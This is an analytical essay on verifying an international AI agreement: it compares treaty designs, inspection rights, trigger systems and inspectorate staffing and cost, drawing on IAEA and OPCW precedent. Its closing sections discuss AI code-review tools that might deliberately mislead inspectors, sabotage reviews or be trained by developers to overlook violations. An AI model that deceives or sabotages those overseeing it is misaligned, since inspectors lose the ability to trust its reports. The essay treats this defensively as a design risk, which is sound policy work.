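MIRI's draft sets up two bodies. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the chip registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. Above it, an Executive Council would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the Director-General who runs the technical body. At first, the council's only members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree before the council could act, but either one alone could veto a decision of the technical body. MIRI describes the draft as a bilateral agreement that other countries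 would join later.

The two governments would have their most direct control over training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run could begin, the developer's government would have to give the technical body an estimate of the run's size and access to all the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would go to the site, check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and decide whether to give written approval. Either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes, but they could not take away data or storage devices. The technical body could monitor the run, ask for copies of the model, and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

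Each government could therefore stop the other's training runs. The article that creates this power sets no deadline for a decision, does not require inspectors to give reasons, and gives the host no way to reject an individual inspector. If the American inspector blocked a harmless Chinese translation model, the Chinese inspector could block an American model the next day. MIRI can accept such a deadlock because it aims to stop AI from becoming more powerful. The same rule would be a serious fault in an agreement meant to let safe development continue.

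A deadlock over inspections would be worse from MIRI's point of view, because it would protect a country that was cheating. Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. If the council approved an inspection, the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, but it would not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

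Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China each run its own verification effort through its intelligence services, alongside the council's work. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it received, unfiltered. This is the draft's strongest point as an arrangement between rivals because, as under the INF Treaty, neither would have to trust a neutral official's summary. American analysts could study Chinese chip registers and training records themselves. But they could not enter a suspected undeclared site without China's consent.

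Both governments would presumably have to agree to recall the Director-General, so the United States could not do what it did to Bustani and remove one over China's objection. But the two governments together could recall a Director-General without stating a cause or holding a hearing. Both would also have to consent to a second four-year term, so a Director-General who wanted one would have a reason to avoid offending either.

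Only council members would pay for the regular budget, on a scale they set themselves. If the council's two members paid equally, a default by either would cost the technical body half its income, compared with 22% when the United States defaults at the OPCW. The inspectors who approve training runs might be less affected by a default, since they represent their governments, which would probably pay their salaries.

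The draft would also allow sites that matter to national security, such as military data centres, to have more automatic monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues concede that some parties might think this unfair. These sites would also be an obvious place for a government to cheat.

### Duties without authority for other states

Under MIRI's draft, other states would take on most of the duties without a share in running the agreement. If a Brazilian university wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector would have to come and sign the approval, and either could refuse. The technical body could ask for a copy of the finished model, and the rule against withholding information could be read as requiring it to share that copy with Washington and Beijing. UNSCOM lost much of its reputation because one government used its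 inspections to gather intelligence, and MIRI's draft would entitle two governments to the inspectors' information.

Brazil could request a challenge inspection in the United States, but the Americans could veto it. The United States and China could together order one in Brazil. Brazil would have some protection, because it could reject members of the inspection team. It could also formally question another state's conduct and expect an explanation within five days. It would pay nothing towards the regular budget. The council might invite it to join a debate, but not to vote.

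Taiwan would be in an even more awkward position. It makes most of the world's AI chips, so the technical body would have to monitor its factories, and China would have a veto over that body. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites through an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying this arrangement. That would solve the problem of Taiwan's legal status, but China would still have a veto over the inspectors, which it does not have at the IAEA.

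Scher and colleagues argue that two-power control reflects who leads in AI, and that the agreement can adapt faster if few governments have to approve each change. They expect nearly all other states to follow once the United States and China join. The draft gives those states a strong incentive to join, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. But states that join mainly to keep their chip supply may feel little loyalty to the rules. Belfield proposes a similar restriction on chip sales and acknowledges that critics could say it divides countries unfairly, as they have said of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India refused to join that treaty for this reason and later built nuclear weapons.

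Adding members to the council would not fully answer the complaint, because under the consensus rule each new member could also block inspections of its own sites. It would be better to let a challenge inspection go ahead unless most of the agreement's members voted against it. Brazil would then have some power over the United States, which would also give the United States a reason to refuse the change.

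### Inspectors inside AI companies

Whole-lab inspection would give inspectors access to far more than MIRI's training rules would. Choussat and Khoja would let them read a company's internal communications, work logs, code and computing records, walk around its offices and data centres, and question its staff. They compare this access to that of a company's head of information security, but without the power to change anything. Much of the material already exists, because companies log their experiments and, according to Choussat and Khoja, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI systems to search these records for possible violations.

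With this access, inspectors could enforce rules that they could not enforce by counting chips. To stop AI systems from designing their successors without human control, for example, they could find the jobs using the most computing power and check whether they were research into more capable AI. They could limit how long AI agents worked unsupervised. They could also inspect the data for post-training, which is any training after a model's initial training, and allow work on medicine or safety while forbidding work that made the model more capable in general.

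The best argument for the proposal is that it needs no new technology. Harack and colleagues expect reliable checks on data-centre computations to take about five years to develop, and whole-lab inspection could be used in the meantime. Permanent inspectors are also normal in some industries. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But those inspectors work for the government that regulates the plants, whereas Choussat and Khoja would admit officials from a rival government. They cite as a precedent the Soviet and American inspectors who counted each other's missiles, but the Americans at Votkinsk could not enter the factory they were monitoring.

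Choussat and Khoja give no figures for the number of inspectors or the cost. They do not say how governments would vet inspectors, whether a host could refuse one, or what would happen to an inspector who passed on secrets. Their main security measure is read-only access, which stops inspectors from altering a company's systems but not from learning how it trains its models.

Choussat and Khoja answer the espionage objection by arguing that secrets are already leaking. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat systems that many colleagues can read. Governments can bribe or coerce staff, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware. They conclude that a country racing ahead would lose its secrets to its rival anyway, so mutual inspection would change little.

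The argument is persuasive for ideas that hundreds of employees already know, and the Google engineer Linwei Ding showed how much one insider can take. It is weaker for everything else inspectors would see. A spy usually gets part of a company's work, at some risk and after some delay, whereas an inspector would get nearly all of it legally and at once, including enough about the company's networks to help hackers later. If one country was ahead, it would also lose more than its rival, because the rival would have more to learn. Stolen methods would be less useful while an agreement was working, since the thief could not openly use them in a banned training run, but they would regain their value as soon as the agreement collapsed.

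AI systems could reduce the exposure of a company's code by reading it in place of human inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes automated reviews that would report only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm, and keep the rest of the code private. Inspectors would have to confirm that each review covered the right code, that nobody could trick the reviewing AI, and that the AI would not sabotage the review. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors might use the company's own AI agents for their searches, which would make it harder to rule out trickery or sabotage.

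Another objection came from a reader on LessWrong, an online forum where *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also appeared. The reader argued that governments would keep inspectors out of classified sites, and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in an important technology. The reply was that large numbers of chips are hard to hide and that other states could punish a refusal, even by sabotaging the site, as they have done with nuclear facilities. In the article, Choussat and Khoja propose export controls and cyberattacks on training runs if either country withdraws access.

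Iran is a poor precedent for this kind of enforcement, because the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium after the 2025 bombing. Sabotage might similarly slow a secret AI project while leaving inspectors less able to tell what remained of it. It would also be much more dangerous between two nuclear-armed states.

### A permanent organisation with automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely less on people stationed at laboratories. Their organisation would first monitor remotely, through a network collecting data on electricity use, semiconductor exports and cloud computing, along with any operating data companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, and would visit others when the network detected an anomaly or a member requested an inspection. The researchers model the institution on the OPCW, partly because of its experience with private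 industry, and the monitoring on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, whose network, planned to have 337 facilities, detects signs of nuclear explosions.

In the treaty data, international bodies used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. A permanent organisation can build up cameras and sensors over decades. The IAEA, for example, receives data from more than 1,400 cameras, according to an agency passage that Scher and colleagues quote.

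The most original part of the design is the automatic trigger. An unusual pattern of computing would start an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. This addresses a weakness of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have never requested a challenge inspection. A small state that depended on American or Chinese trade would not have to risk a quarrel by requesting an inspection itself.

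However, the nuclear-test network can detect an underground explosion without the tester's help, because the explosion sends waves through the earth to sensors in other countries. A training run produces no comparable signal. An AI network would depend on governments for much of its data on electricity and exports, and a cheat would not volunteer accurate operating data. Satellites would help, since Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. But finding a data centre does not show whether it is training a new model or running an old one for customers.

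The triggers would also produce false alarms. Suppose the network monitored 1,000 sites, two of which were breaking the rules, and it flagged both and 5% of the rest. Inspectors would make 52 visits, 50 of them to honest operators. A stricter trigger would cause fewer wasted visits but might miss a violation. Whoever set the trigger would largely decide which sites inspectors visited, so the United States and China would probably demand a veto over the setting. A veto would bring back much of the political control that the triggers were supposed to avoid.

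Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want the treaty to forbid interference with members' own satellites and other means of surveillance. They describe such a clause as novel in a multilateral treaty, and all ten examples in their data come from bilateral ones. Scher and colleagues, though, find similar language in the multilateral nuclear test ban treaty of 1996.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave staffing, trigger calibration and the details of access for later work. If the organisation copied the OPCW's rules, other states would have more authority than under either of the two-power designs. But a state could still refuse to admit inspectors summoned by an automatic trigger, and it could already have rejected the experts best able to investigate.

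Belfield would build a similar organisation, an International AI Agency, in five stages: national institutes test models, form a network, agree on standards, begin monitoring compliance and finally try out inspections of data centres. He considers an agency of American allies without China more likely at first, partly because of worries about Chinese espionage. Such an agency could train inspectors and test procedures at sites in allied countries, but it could not tell Washington whether China was restraining its own developers.

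### The case against inspecting AI

Some critics reject inspection for AI altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email "with no inspectable change in inventory". They say that computing time, model weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument, and that they then edited it.

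The legal brief example is a good objection to an agreement about how people use AI, but the three designs mostly concern how developers build it. An inspector checking the size of a training run does not need to know what customers will later do with the model. In a related reply to people who call AI intangible, Belfield says that a trained model may be, but frontier training needs enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. He adds that many steps in producing AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers.

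Algorithmic progress is a bigger problem for inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match the results of today's 10²⁴ FLOP run with 10²² FLOP, the level below which MIRI's draft requires no inspection. The technical body could lower the threshold, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better algorithms, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre because a few people can do it with little equipment.

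Dodge and Hochberg's other main argument is political. They expect China to sign an agreement, break it and benefit while the United States obeys. Inspectors exist because governments expect cheating, so this is partly an argument for strong inspections. But Dodge and Hochberg point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty between the wars and did not stop it, a kind of failure that good inspectors cannot prevent. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, similarly warns that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. It describes an agreement whose parties decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be.

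In MIRI's draft, the council decides whether a state has broken the rules. If that decision needs consensus, as the draft's general rule suggests, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The other country could still act on its own evidence or leave the agreement, but third countries would have no official finding to support.

Dodge and Hochberg propose that the United States and its allies instead deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, software and cloud services. They admit that enforcement has gaps, and mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Export controls therefore also depend on finding out where the chips went, which American officials would have to do without permission to look inside Chinese data centres. Because the controls would not restrain American developers, they would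 give China no reason to slow down.

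## How many inspectors an AI agreement would need and what they would cost

The founders of an inspectorate would have to estimate its size before recruiting anyone or asking states for money. Current designs for AI inspectors give little help with this. The best guide is the IAEA, which publishes how much its inspectors do. Its workload can be used to estimate the staff needed for a hypothetical agreement covering 50 sites, say 40 large data centres and the main offices of ten leading developers.

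### What the IAEA's inspectors do in a year

The IAEA reports that it carried out 3,136 verifications at 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2023 and spent 14,302 days in the field. The workload has changed little since. In 2024 it made more than 3,150 verifications at over 1,380 places. The total for 2025 was nearly 3,000, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The halt to inspections in Iran that June may explain part of the decline.

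The number of inspectors is less certain. Borchers's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives 350, which would mean about 41 field days each in 2023. An IAEA brochure describes a core group of "over 275", which would mean about 52. The figure of 350 may include staff who inspect only occasionally. The IAEA's figure is probably better for planning.

The IAEA's official definition of a field day, published in a glossary, includes the travel and rest that go with each inspection. Some of the 14,000 field days may therefore not have been spent on site, although the IAEA reported Massimo Aparo, the head of its safeguards department, as saying that inspectors had spent them at nuclear facilities and other locations. On average, a verification took 4.6 field days in total across all the inspectors who went, and each location received 2.3 verifications a year.

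Individual sites differ widely from these averages. The glossary gives the maximum routine inspection the IAEA may carry out at each kind of facility, measured in person-days. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to the site for up to eight hours. The limit for a reactor is 50 a year. For a plant handling plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, it is at least 450 and rises with the square root of the amount of material. AI sites would probably vary as much, since a data centre that only serves customers needs less attention than one that trains new models.

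### Four visits a year

If inspectors visit sites periodically, the number needed is:

inspectors = sites × visits per year × people per team × days per visit ÷ field days per inspector

Suppose four people visit each of the 50 sites four times a year, for five days each time. That takes 50 × 4 × 4 × 5, or 4,000 inspector-days. If each inspector spends 40 days a year in the field, the inspectorate needs 100 inspectors.

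If each inspector worked 52 field days, the inspectorate would need only 77 inspectors. But the IAEA's field days include travel, so a team that spends five days on site might use seven. That raises the total to 5,600 days, which would take 108 inspectors. The two corrections nearly cancel out, so 100 is still a reasonable round number.

Each site would receive 80 person-days of inspection a year, more than the IAEA may routinely spend at a reactor, but inspectors would be present on only 20 days of the year. Under the assumptions behind MIRI's draft treaty, 10,000 H100 chips could complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. Inspectors who came every three months would almost never see such a run in progress, so they would have to detect it from activity logs or data from monitoring devices.

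Inspectors would have a better chance of catching a longer project, especially if the operator could not predict their visits. The IAEA already makes some inspections at random and some without notice. Suppose a banned project lasts 30 days. A five-day visit overlaps with it if the visit starts on any of 34 days in the year, so one random visit has about a 9% chance of overlapping. Four random visits have a 32% chance between them, but an operator who knew all four dates in advance could avoid them. Twelve random visits have a 69% chance, but would take 300 inspectors instead of 100.

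### Two inspectors always on site

The proposals for inspectors inside AI companies imply a much larger staff. Keeping one post filled day and night takes 8,760 hours of work a year. After holidays, sickness and training, one person can work about 1,600 hours, or 200 eight-hour days, so each post needs about 5.5 people. Two posts at each of 50 sites would need about 550 inspectors.

These inspectors would have to live near the sites. If they flew in from headquarters and spent only 52 days a year in the field, the inspectorate would need about 2,100 of them, even ignoring travel time. But resident inspectors may grow close to their hosts. One American inspector married his escort from Votkinsk. Moving inspectors regularly would reduce this risk but add to the cost.

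Most of the 550 inspectors would cover nights and weekends. If two inspectors were present only during working hours, about 2,000 hours a year, each post would need 1.25 people and the total would fall to 125. But clusters run all night, so the inspectorate would need devices it trusted to record what happened while no inspectors were present.

The IAEA's definition of continuous inspection similarly lets inspectors keep track of nuclear material by witnessing important operations and checking the records, without having to be in the building at all times. AI inspectors could likewise be present when chips arrive or a large training run begins. This would work only if the developer could not start a run without the inspectors noticing, which again depends on the devices.

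Keeping inspectors at a data centre full-time is also less useful than its cost suggests, because they cannot tell what chips are computing by looking at them. Resident inspectors would be more useful at a developer's offices, where they could question researchers and follow up an odd record the same day.

### Pay and support

Inspectors might earn from $130,000 a year, the top of the range at existing agencies, to $1 million if hired from an AI company. The inspectorate would also need analysts, laboratories, equipment and offices. The IAEA's accounts give a rough idea of these costs.

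In 2023 the agency's safeguards department employed 848 people, of whom 275 were inspectors. Safeguards work had a regular budget of €162 million and another €28 million in extra funding, about $209 million in all at $1.10 to the euro. Paying each inspector $130,000 would take $36 million of this. The other $173 million, about $630,000 per inspector, covers the rest of the staff, travel, equipment and the inspectors' own pensions.

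| | Four visits a year | Two inspectors always present |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 100 | 550 |
| Support, at $630,000 per inspector | $63 million | $346.5 million |
| Total if each inspector earns $130,000 | $76 million | $418 million |
| Total if each inspector earns $1 million | $163 million | $896.5 million |

If inspectors received ordinary pay, support would cost nearly five times as much as their salaries, so a government that budgeted only for salaries would badly underestimate the total cost.

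The support figure is probably too high for constant presence, because an inspector who watches a site at night does not need two more analysts at headquarters. If support stayed at $63 million, 550 inspectors on ordinary pay would cost about $135 million instead of $418 million. But an AI inspectorate would have to protect AI companies' secrets, which the IAEA does not. Stronger computer security and payments to former inspectors waiting to take new jobs would raise the cost.

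Annual budgets also leave out much of the start-up cost. According to the IAEA, its safeguards department had about 55,600 pieces of equipment and other items in use by June 2025, acquired over many years for more than €259 million. A new inspectorate would have to buy or borrow much of its equipment before its first inspection, and equipment borrowed from governments could contain hidden circuits.

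### The assumptions that matter most

The next table starts with four visits a year to 50 sites by inspectors on $130,000, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Inspectors | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $76 million |
| Half the inspectors are machine-learning experts on $1 million | 100 | $120 million |
| All the inspectors are such experts | 100 | $163 million |
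| Two people present during working hours | 125 | $95 million |
| Two people always present | 550 | $418 million |
| 500 sites instead of 50 | 1,000 | $760 million |

The number of sites could change the result most, because that number depends on how small a cluster the agreement covers. A million H100s could fill ten data centres with 100,000 chips each, 100 with 10,000 each, or 62,500 clusters of sixteen. If the agreement set a low threshold, inspectors could not visit every cluster four times a year. They would have to visit the large ones regularly and inspect a sample of the small ones.

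Keeping inspectors constantly present multiplies the number of staff needed by 5.5. The share of experts affects cost less, since a staff made up entirely of experts would cost only about twice as much as one with none. But there may not be enough experts to hire at any price. If one of the two people always present at each of the 50 sites had to be a machine-learning expert, the inspectorate would need about 275 experts, more than twice the technical staff of the UK AI Security Institute.

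A mixed arrangement would need far fewer inspectors. The inspectorate could keep two people, one of them an expert, at each of the ten developers day and night, and send teams to the 40 data centres four times a year. This would take about 110 inspectors for the developers, including 55 experts, and 80 for the data centres. If experts were paid $1 million a year and everyone else $130,000, the 190 inspectors and their support would cost about $192 million a year. The IAEA spends a similar amount on safeguards, but covers about 27 times as many sites.

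This cost seems affordable for states that consider frontier AI a serious danger. A 0.1% levy on the biggest technology companies' 2025 capital spending would have raised twice as much. Recruiting the 55 experts would be harder than raising the money.

Training could also delay the start. The IAEA's six-month introductory course took 11 new inspectors in each of two recent rounds. At 22 a year, an AI inspectorate would need nearly nine years to train 190 people and 25 years to train 550, not counting replacements for anyone who left. It would have to run much larger classes or, as UNMOVIC did, courses of only a few weeks.

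### AI tools for reading code and logs

The inspectorate could reduce its need for experts by having AI systems read code and logs. The IAEA has begun to use AI for a simpler task, reviewing surveillance camera images, which takes up much of its inspectors' time. According to the IAEA's 2025 report, image-recognition software substantially reduces this time. The agency has authorised the software at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan.

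Agency staff also use a chatbot based on a large language model for administrative work. It runs offline, so confidential data stays on the agency's own computers. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a wider programme, called SGAi, to find more uses for AI and set rules for it. The agency hopes this will help it cope with a growing workload and a strained budget.

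Reviewing camera pictures is a much narrower task than reading training code. A camera usually films the same room, and the software looks for known kinds of object or movement. A developer who wanted to hide a banned method in training code could spread it over many files or describe it as something else. The IAEA's experience therefore supports using AI to sort routine records, but provides little evidence about whether AI could find deliberate concealment.

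The time saved would depend heavily on how often a tool raised false alarms. Suppose each of the 50 sites logs 10,000 computing jobs a day and the tool wrongly flags one job in a thousand. Inspectors would receive 500 false alarms a day in total. If each took half an hour to check, inspectors would need about 57 full-time staff to check them all. A tool that wrongly flagged one job in a hundred would require 570, more than it would take to keep two people at every site.

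Missed violations are harder to count, because nobody knows how many there were. The inspectorate could estimate a tool's miss rate by planting examples of banned methods in copies of real code. If the tool found all 60 examples in a test, it would probably miss fewer than 5% of violations of that kind, because a tool that missed 5% would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 60. A developer might still hide a violation in a way the testers had not thought of.

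The tool might also deliberately mislead inspectors. METR found Anthropic's evidence too weak to confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models, and an inspectorate that used one of them would face the same uncertainty.

### Tools made by the companies under inspection

The inspectorate would have to examine the companies that make the most capable AI tools. A developer would know its own model's weaknesses better than the inspectors did, so it could write code that the model tended to misread. It could also train the model to overlook a particular pattern. Even if it did neither, a rival government would have good reason to doubt a report that relied on that developer's product.

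The obvious precaution is never to use a company's model to inspect that company. The inspectorate could check one American developer's code with another's model, but China might suspect the two companies of protecting each other. Using a Chinese model would address that concern, but the United States would then suspect bias against the American developer. The inspectorate could instead run both an American and a Chinese model on the same code and have inspectors follow up anything that either flagged. If each model missed 10% of violations independently, together they would miss only 1%. The real figure would probably be higher, because models trained on similar data are likely to miss some of the same violations.

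None of the companies should see what the inspectors see, so the inspectorate would have to run each model on its own machines at the inspected site, as the IAEA runs its chatbot offline, instead of sending code to the model maker's servers. Sixteen H100s have just enough memory to hold a one-terabyte model, and putting a set at each of the ten developers would cost about $5 million in total at 2025 prices. But a company might refuse to lend its best model, because it would have to trust the inspectorate with the weights on machines inside a competitor's building.

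Models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's, avoid this problem. Inspectors could run them offline without the maker's help, and every government could test the same version. These models might be less capable than the newest private ones, which matters most if the inspected company uses a private model to disguise its code. Inspectors also can't tell just from having the weights whether the maker trained the model to ignore something.

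The inspectorate could build its own tools, but that would take money and experts. The IAEA, which increasingly relies on voluntary contributions for new capabilities, is exploring a fund that could accept money, services and equipment from private companies. This may be a sensible way for a nuclear agency to pay for innovation, but an AI inspectorate that copied it could end up accepting software from the developers it was supposed to inspect.

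It would be safer to use AI to choose the order in which people read the code, but not to clear a site. Human specialists would check a random sample of the code that the tools had passed, including some from every developer. If someone had hidden a violation in 20 files, reading a random 5% of all files would have about a 64% chance of including at least one. If the violation was in a single file, the chance would be only 5%. The specialists would still have to recognise the violation.

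The largest saving under the mixed arrangement would come at night. If tools could monitor the logs and alert an expert when something looked wrong, the expert posts at the ten developers would need filling only during working hours. The inspectorate would then need about 13 experts for those posts instead of 55, saving about $68 million a year. But it would have far fewer people able to notice if the tools stopped working properly.
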